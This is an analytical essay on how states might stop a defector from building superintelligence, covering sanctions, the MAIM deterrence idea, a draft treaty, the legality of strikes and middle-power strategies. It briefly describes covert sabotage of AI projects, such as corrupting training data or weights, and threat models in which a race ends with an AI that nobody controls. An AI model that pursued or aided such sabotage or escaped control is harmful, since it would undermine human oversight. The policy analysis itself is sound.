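### Sanctions and limits on researchers

Sanctions would add to the pressure of an embargo. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-member states, which would hurt a government that hoped to earn money from its models but not one that wanted them for its spies or army. General trade sanctions hurt more, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. If South Korea defected, for example, a trade ban would cut off much of the world's supply of memory for AI chips.

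Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Nicholas Miller found that the threat of sanctions works mainly on states that depend on the country making the threat, and mainly before they start a nuclear programme.

Other states could also try to keep skilled people away from a defector. Under the MIRI team's proposed agreement, member states would forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere in the world, including by funding it, teaching or supplying equipment. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue the work could face arrest on leaving it. If a company in one country hired somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to prohibit the part that happened on its own territory.

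Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical. That is few enough to make it practical for other states to pay them not to work for a defector. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre in Moscow to find peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, partly so that nobody else would hire them. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to do harmless work would cost $5 billion a year, which is the top estimate for Israel's proposed national AI plan.

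Governments would find it harder to restrict knowledge than to restrict people. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, but academics published the methods anyway and programmers abroad used them. Published papers already contain much of what a defector would need to know about AI. A ban on teaching or publishing would also block a lot of harmless work, and American courts might strike it down. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban was constitutional.

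### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that the great powers can already deter one another from trying to build superintelligence first. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A power with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone could die. Its rivals lose either way, so they would rather disable the project than wait, and a power that expects this has little reason to start.

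These threats are mainly between the United States and China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors who may not respond to threats, and want to keep chips away from them instead. MAIM therefore offers no solution for an outsider like North Korea beyond the same methods of sabotage, which would also work on its data centres.

A state trying to stop a defector would start by spying on the developers' messages to learn what they were building and where. An unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack might be enough to get access. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt the training data or the weights, or make the chips fail more often. Large training runs go wrong for many ordinary reasons, so the developer might never notice the interference. If covert methods failed, the state could openly delete code, or use a cyberattack to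 shut down the cooling or a nearby power station. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centre, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these would probably be unnecessary. The last resort would be attacks on many sites at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, each side has to know that the other is willing and able to carry it out. Both need to know the order of the steps in an escalation, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They also have to be able to tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service, which might require inspections.

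The threat of a strike also works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried site would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. They suggest that the powers agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

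A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a project costs K, success would be worth V, and rivals have a chance q of disabling it in time. The project is worth starting if

(1 − q)V > K

If success would be worth 100 times the cost, rivals need a 99% chance of stopping the project to make it a bad bet. No intelligence service could promise that. Now suppose they also impose a penalty P whenever they stop it. The project is then worth starting only if

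(1 − q)V > K + qP

If the penalty (P) is as large as the value of the prize (V), about a 50% chance of incurring it is enough to deter a state. This may be why the escalation ladder ends with threats against other targets. Destroying a rival's computers takes away only what it spent on them, which is a weak deterrent when the prize is world domination.

### Would the threat work?

MAIM has no trigger as obvious as the missile launch in nuclear deterrence, since a state may attack whenever it believes a rival's project is too dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to a red line when it warns about AI systems that carry out AI research entirely by themselves. But Dario Amodei says that AI already does much of the work of building its successors, so a rival would have to judge when it had begun to do all of it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI team's draft agreement, argues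 in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line should be drawn earlier, because automated research could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching its rival's chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer this in part, with a point that is fair for states that have nothing to hide. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to open their data centres to inspection, because a state that can prove its project is harmless is less likely to lose it.

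Dispersed computing makes sabotage harder. If a developer spreads a training run over ten sites and can continue with eight, an attacker has to disable at least three at about the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that most computing power will stay in a few large data centres. In case that changes, the paper proposes AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether it is building a forbidden model. Sabotage would then depend on an inspection agreement, although MAIM was supposed to work without one.

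The most worrying objection is that MAIM could start a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The original paper proposes relying on cyberattacks, which cause fewer casualties and are easier to deny. This lowers the risk of war, but it also weakens deterrence, because a government that can't tell sabotage from a software fault won't know it has been warned.

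Most of the evidence on sabotage comes from Iran. In 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran kept enriching, and by June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs. Stuxnet probably delayed the program, but it plainly didn't deter Iran from continuing.

Iran itself later attacked data centres, striking three Amazon sites in the Gulf with drones the day after the United States and Israel went to war with it in 2026. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts. Water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Brookings notes that owners can reinforce buildings, move them underground or install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

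The attack supports the claim that data centres are hard to defend, even against a country much weaker than the one whose company owns them. It provides no evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop an AI project. It also didn't need to know which of the commercial cloud sites it targeted, if any, was training a dangerous model, whereas a state practising MAIM would.

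### What the draft agreement would do to outsiders

Scher and colleagues replace MAIM's vague red line with numerical limits on training. Under their draft agreement, anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This also applies to states that never signed. Non-members may not own chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and members must help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop non-members' projects.

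The agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough for ordinary national projects to exceed it. India's EKA-1, for example, took slightly more than that to train. If India stayed outside the agreement and trained a similar model after the agreement took effect, members could treat that modest language model as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Any member with credible evidence could then take what the draft calls "protective actions" on its own. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other methods, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It couldn't occupy territory or try to overthrow the defector's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate,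 and an Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. These are also the two countries most likely to carry out a strike. Either could block a finding against itself, so a small state that one of them attacked by mistake would depend on the attacker to admit it.

A member that wants to leave would have to give up its chip-making equipment and large chip clusters during its one-year notice period, and could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues doubt that rules like these would restrain a determined government, and list stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Such a switch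 would make withdrawal pointless, but it would also let one country disable the other's hospitals and air defences in an unrelated crisis, so it's hard to imagine either accepting it for chips that do anything important.

### Would force be legal?

The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

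Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would endanger every state so quickly that self-defence may require attacking first. Their own reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter stretches the text, since training a model isn't an armed attack. Many governments do accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The usual standard dates from 1841, when the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might lead to something dangerous several models later doesn't meet that standard. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had started operating, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

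MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for legal military action. But Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council as a body, while the draft agreement would let one of its members use it alone. The members' promise not to treat such attacks as aggression wouldn't solve this problem, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't signed.

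The Security Council could authorise a strike on a small outsider if none of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) objected, but never on one of those five, because each has a veto.

MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody attacks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be, and MAIM depends on making such threats well known. Spying is less of a problem, because international law doesn't clearly prohibit it. A cyberattack that wrecks a power station is legally much closer to a bombing. The law didn't prevent the strikes on Iran, but a state planning a legally doubtful strike will find fewer governments willing to share intelligence or open their airspace.

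### Three defectors

Other states have the most options against a small country that imports everything and wants to put 10,000 H100s in one building. The chip sellers can refuse the order, and the threat of sanctions is strongest at this stage because the government hasn't yet spent anything. If a foreign company owns the chips, it can turn them off. If the government buys them secretly, for about $310 million at 2025 prices, a cyberattack on the cooling system could stop the work. An embargo would then make damaged chips hard to replace, so sabotage and chip controls are more effective together than separately. The main difficulty is speed, since 10,000 H100s can pass the MIRI team's limit in three days and nobody can take back a model once the government has copied it.

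A strike on a nuclear-armed outsider's AI programme can be too dangerous to attempt. Suppose the programme has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, a strike would halve that chance, and the strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war in which the outsider's missiles would be aimed at the attacker's cities. The strike would reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and add two points to the risk of nuclear war, so it makes sense only for a government that considers extinction more than four times as bad as a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares would surely say that it is. But a government that puts the programme's risk at 0.01% would have to consider extinction more than 400 times as bad.

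This leaves chip controls and covert sabotage. They could delay North Korea for years, because it has few legal ways to buy chips and a small economy. India is a harder case. Its dependence on imported chips gives the sellers a great deal of power over it, but they might soon stop using that power, as they did after its nuclear tests.

Most of these tools fail against a great power. China makes many of its own chips, trades with almost everyone and can veto any resolution against it. If the United States were the defector, the countries best placed to stop it would be the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the machines, chips and memory that its developers need, but all three rely on American protection. The remaining check is the other great power, which can either sabotage the project and risk a war, or restart its own programme. The threat to restart is more believable,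 but carrying it out would resume the race that the agreement was supposed to end.

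## Which geopolitical scenarios follow?

Four scenarios follow from two questions: whether capable systems become cheap slowly or quickly, and whether the leading developers keep their lead. Suppose "slowly" means that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and "quickly" means tenfold or more. The leaders could lose their lead if China overtook the United States, if they paused while others carried on, or if models stopped improving and everyone else reached the same ceiling. Different states could act alone in each scenario:

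| | Leaders keep their lead | Leaders lose their lead |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall slowly | The United States, with China some months behind | The United States and China, and perhaps a joint project by richer outsiders |
| Costs fall quickly | Dozens of states up to last year's level, but only the leaders beyond it | Dozens of states, some with models as good as anyone's |

### What others could prevent, and what to watch for

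If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls slowly and the leaders stay ahead, an outsider that can manage a training run of 10^24 FLOP will need almost six years to match a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. By then the leading models will be far more capable. Chip suppliers could stop most national programmes by refusing to sell, and a compute threshold would stay useful for years. A lag of a year between the best closed and open-weight models would point to this scenario, especially if Chinese developers were also blaming late releases on a shortage of chips. The lag was 93 days in early December 2026.

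If costs fall quickly but the leaders stay ahead, the same outsider waits less than three years. Nobody could stop dozens of governments from getting models good enough for mass surveillance and ordinary hacking. If the leaders shared their systems, other states could still defend themselves where the outcome depends on having the better one. An early sign would be a developer with about a thousand chips matching a year-old frontier model without distilling it. Distillation has to be ruled out because the leaders can cut it off, which nobody can do with a better training method once a developer has it. The evidence from 2026 fits this scenario best, although it's unclear how much of the fall in costs comes from copying stronger models.

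If costs fall slowly and the leaders lose their lead, chip suppliers could still stop a small state, but only the United States and China could do much to stop each other. The clearest sign of this scenario would be independent testers ranking a Chinese model first for several months in a row. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily benefit, because Chinese developers might publish fewer of their models' weights once they had a lead to protect.

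If costs fall quickly and the leaders lose their lead, the most optimistic of many governments could decide for everyone, as in the example of the twenty countries. Inspectors would be unable to find such small clusters, so other states could do little except strengthen their defences and threaten to punish any harm. If a developer with a few thousand chips released the world's best model, that would be an unmistakable sign of this scenario, but it would come too late for governments to start tracking chips. An earlier sign would be several frontier models in a row that barely improved on their predecessors while smaller developers kept catching up.

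The two questions aren't independent. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) uses a similar grid and points out that methods which need enormous amounts of compute could both speed up progress and help the leading country. The leaders can also slow the fall in costs for everyone else by blocking distillation.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known published scenario is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is about six months behind. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. No outsider gets near the frontier, because the leader's advantage grows as its AI does the research, and the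 race ends too soon for falling costs to help anyone else.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace it had predicted. Its later update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would automate programming in mid-2027.

The predictions about who leads have a mixed record. The group estimates that China is about seven months behind, close to the six it predicted. But the top American companies are within two months of one another, rather than the predicted three to nine. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing compute acquisition by mid-2026. The group thinks it would have heard if this had happened, though its members say they aren't China experts.

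These grades measure how fast AI is improving. We can't yet tell from them whether automated research would make a lead of a few months decisive, which is the assumption that matters most for other states. Slower progress doesn't help outsiders much. In early 2026, the adjusted estimate was that the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. An outsider with 10^25 FLOP for a training run would need until about then just to match the models of 2026.

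The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a test of the claim that governing AI requires a treaty on compute. Such a treaty works only if dangerous systems continue to need many chips.

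Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, although many of the systems for checking those declarations don't exist. By Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A government that held all of them could perform 10^27 FLOP in under five months.

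Losing the lead might also change which country wants a deal. A reply in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want one, so China would become less interested if it caught up, and the United States more interested.

### Four responses to advanced AI

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the possibilities by how governments respond. They rate the danger of each response as follows:

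| Response | What it needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build the means to halt AI, then use them | Ability to monitor and restrict dangerous work | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for global control | A lasting American lead, and no spread to terrorists | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | Governments staying out as AI becomes strategically important | High | High | Medium | Medium |
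| States hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Projects that rivals can see and disable | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, MIRI, favours a halt. They think light regulation can't last, partly because governments will want more control over a technology that affects their military and economic power. They also expect developers to publish highly capable models under light regulation, which explains the high rating for misuse.

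Cheap training would undermine the other three responses. A halt would have to cover more clusters, including smaller ones, and an American project would have more trouble keeping its capabilities from spreading. Sabotage works best while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, because rivals can find a site of that size. Barnett and Scher add that sabotage requires security good enough to keep terrorists out but too weak to stop rival states.

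### A race that outsiders can't enter

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what happens to everyone else if no agreement prevents an AI race. It assumes that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race then ends with one superpower dominating the world, an AI that nobody controls, or a war started by a losing superpower attacking the leader's programme.

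That attack is likely if progress is predictable or the leader's work is visible, because the follower can then tell when it is about to lose for good. This conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which visibility helps keep the peace. The effect of visibility depends largely on whether the follower can slow the leader without starting a war. Visibility probably helps if a cyberattack would be enough, but if only missiles would work, the follower could use it to decide when to launch them.

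In the model, a middle power depends on events it can't control. It can ally itself with a superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects the ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each of these were 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 41%.

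RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is less certain that a lead in AI would bring dominance. It agrees that the gap between middle and great powers may grow, but expects the leaders to still depend on foreign resources and have trouble putting AI to use. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* doesn't offer a detailed forecast for the scenario where progress levels off before AI can automate research, but it warns that foreign AI companies could then automate much of a middle power's economy and leave its government with less bargaining power.

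Other published scenarios leave more outcomes open. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. An essay reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a disagreement similar to the second question here, about whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly or will find catching up slower and more expensive.

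### Deterrence with more than two AI powers

Threats of sabotage get harder to manage as more states can build dangerous systems. Two powers have one relationship to keep stable. With n powers, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 10 for five powers and 45 for ten. Each government has to watch all the others, and one whose training run fails may not know which rival to blame. The unilateralist's curse also applies to attacks. If any of ten governments can sabotage a project, the most suspicious of them decides whether it goes ahead.

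Smaller states would also need to act sooner than great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes between AI weapons that would let a country subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence and those that would defeat even a nuclear power. A country without nuclear weapons could lose its independence to a rival with the first kind, perhaps while the great powers still felt safe.

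Middle powers can make threats of their own, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that these probably wouldn't reliably deter a superpower. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could cut off supplies to chip buyers and makers, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Britain, France and other nuclear-armed states could threaten to use their weapons. But because AI improves gradually and a nuclear strike can't be scaled to match each step, a rival might not believe the threat or know what would trigger it.

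Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that the United States put some of its data centres where other countries could easily attack them, even in space, so that its allies could punish it for breaking a promise to share access. But an American president would have to agree to this vulnerability, and would have the least reason to do so when allies most needed the leverage. Forethought also advises middle powers that have nuclear weapons to make sure they could still retaliate after an attack.

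### Aligning with a leader

There is no agreed definition of a middle power, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). For AI, the term usually means a state other than the United States and China with enough money, skills or industry to have a choice of strategy. Chatham House describes one option, alignment, in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security.

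The June 2026 cut-off showed how weak such a guarantee can be, since it came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect restrictions to become more aggressive if American systems pull far ahead. They advise governments to find a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off, and think this would be valuable in almost any future. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American AI companies would only make Europe more dependent on them.

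Aligning with both superpowers is getting harder. In June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where his country became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports the US State Department's view that trusted partners in Pax Silica can't also take a substantial part in a competing project. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that staying non-aligned has become difficult because most countries rely on both powers for trade, technology and finance.

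### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could also pool their resources. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) concludes that European countries and their partners could probably assemble enough compute to produce frontier models within a few years, but would need far more investment to keep up afterwards.

South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Mistral's site in France have about 393,000 AI chips installed, promised, approved or planned. By a rough calculation, these chips could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks if each performed like an H100 and all of them worked as one cluster. But they would amount to only about 2% of the world's AI computing power. They also belong to many owners who want them for other work, and most depend on American suppliers.

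ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU and countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share development costs and bet on alternatives to today's methods. Supporters often cite Airbus, which let European countries together compete with American aircraft makers that none could match alone. But Airbus had decades to catch up because aircraft changed slowly.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, accepts the case for a sovereign frontier model if the best systems prove decisive and Washington proves unreliable. He still considers leverage and secure access deals the best option, because middle powers have failed for years to get close to the frontier. They would most need their own model if costs fell slowly and the leaders stayed ahead, but those conditions would also make it hardest to build one.

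### A coalition for restraint

In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has separately promised that Britain will lead on a global agreement, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

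The statement isn't binding, but its signatories could sign a treaty among themselves without waiting for the United States and China. The treaty would keep its members from defecting, but it wouldn't restrain the two leading countries. It may be most useful as an offer to join a later agreement between them. Scher and colleagues expect states with particular leverage over AI development to gain seats alongside the United States and China on their proposed Executive Council.

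This kind of restraint is most useful if the cost of developing advanced AI falls slowly, because a few chip suppliers can then enforce it. If the cost falls quickly, the coalition has to include almost every country.

### Relying on open-weight models

The cheapest option is to download models that others publish. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model, while Saudi Arabia kept its deal with Nvidia for chips. Japan is closely tied to the United States on security, but a professor in Kyoto told Business Standard that it is likely to use Chinese models for less risky work.

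Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that middle powers could bargain for better terms by threatening to switch to open-weight models. The threat works only while those models stay close to the frontier, and it doesn't help a state that needs more chips.

### What the forecasts cover

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not which states will have them. One milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's update for the second quarter of 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of three forecasters, put the chance of reaching this milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

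These figures assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down, so they can't be used to estimate the odds of a binding agreement or of an outsider reaching the frontier.

Experts have offered opinions on outsiders' prospects, but no probabilities. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Business Standard that perhaps only the United States and China can build very large, powerful models. The French company Mistral released a model in October 2026 that beat some advanced Chinese ones, according to the same report, which makes France the outsider most worth watching. The AI Futures Project says only that its plan for a deal between the United States and China is "plausible enough to aim for".
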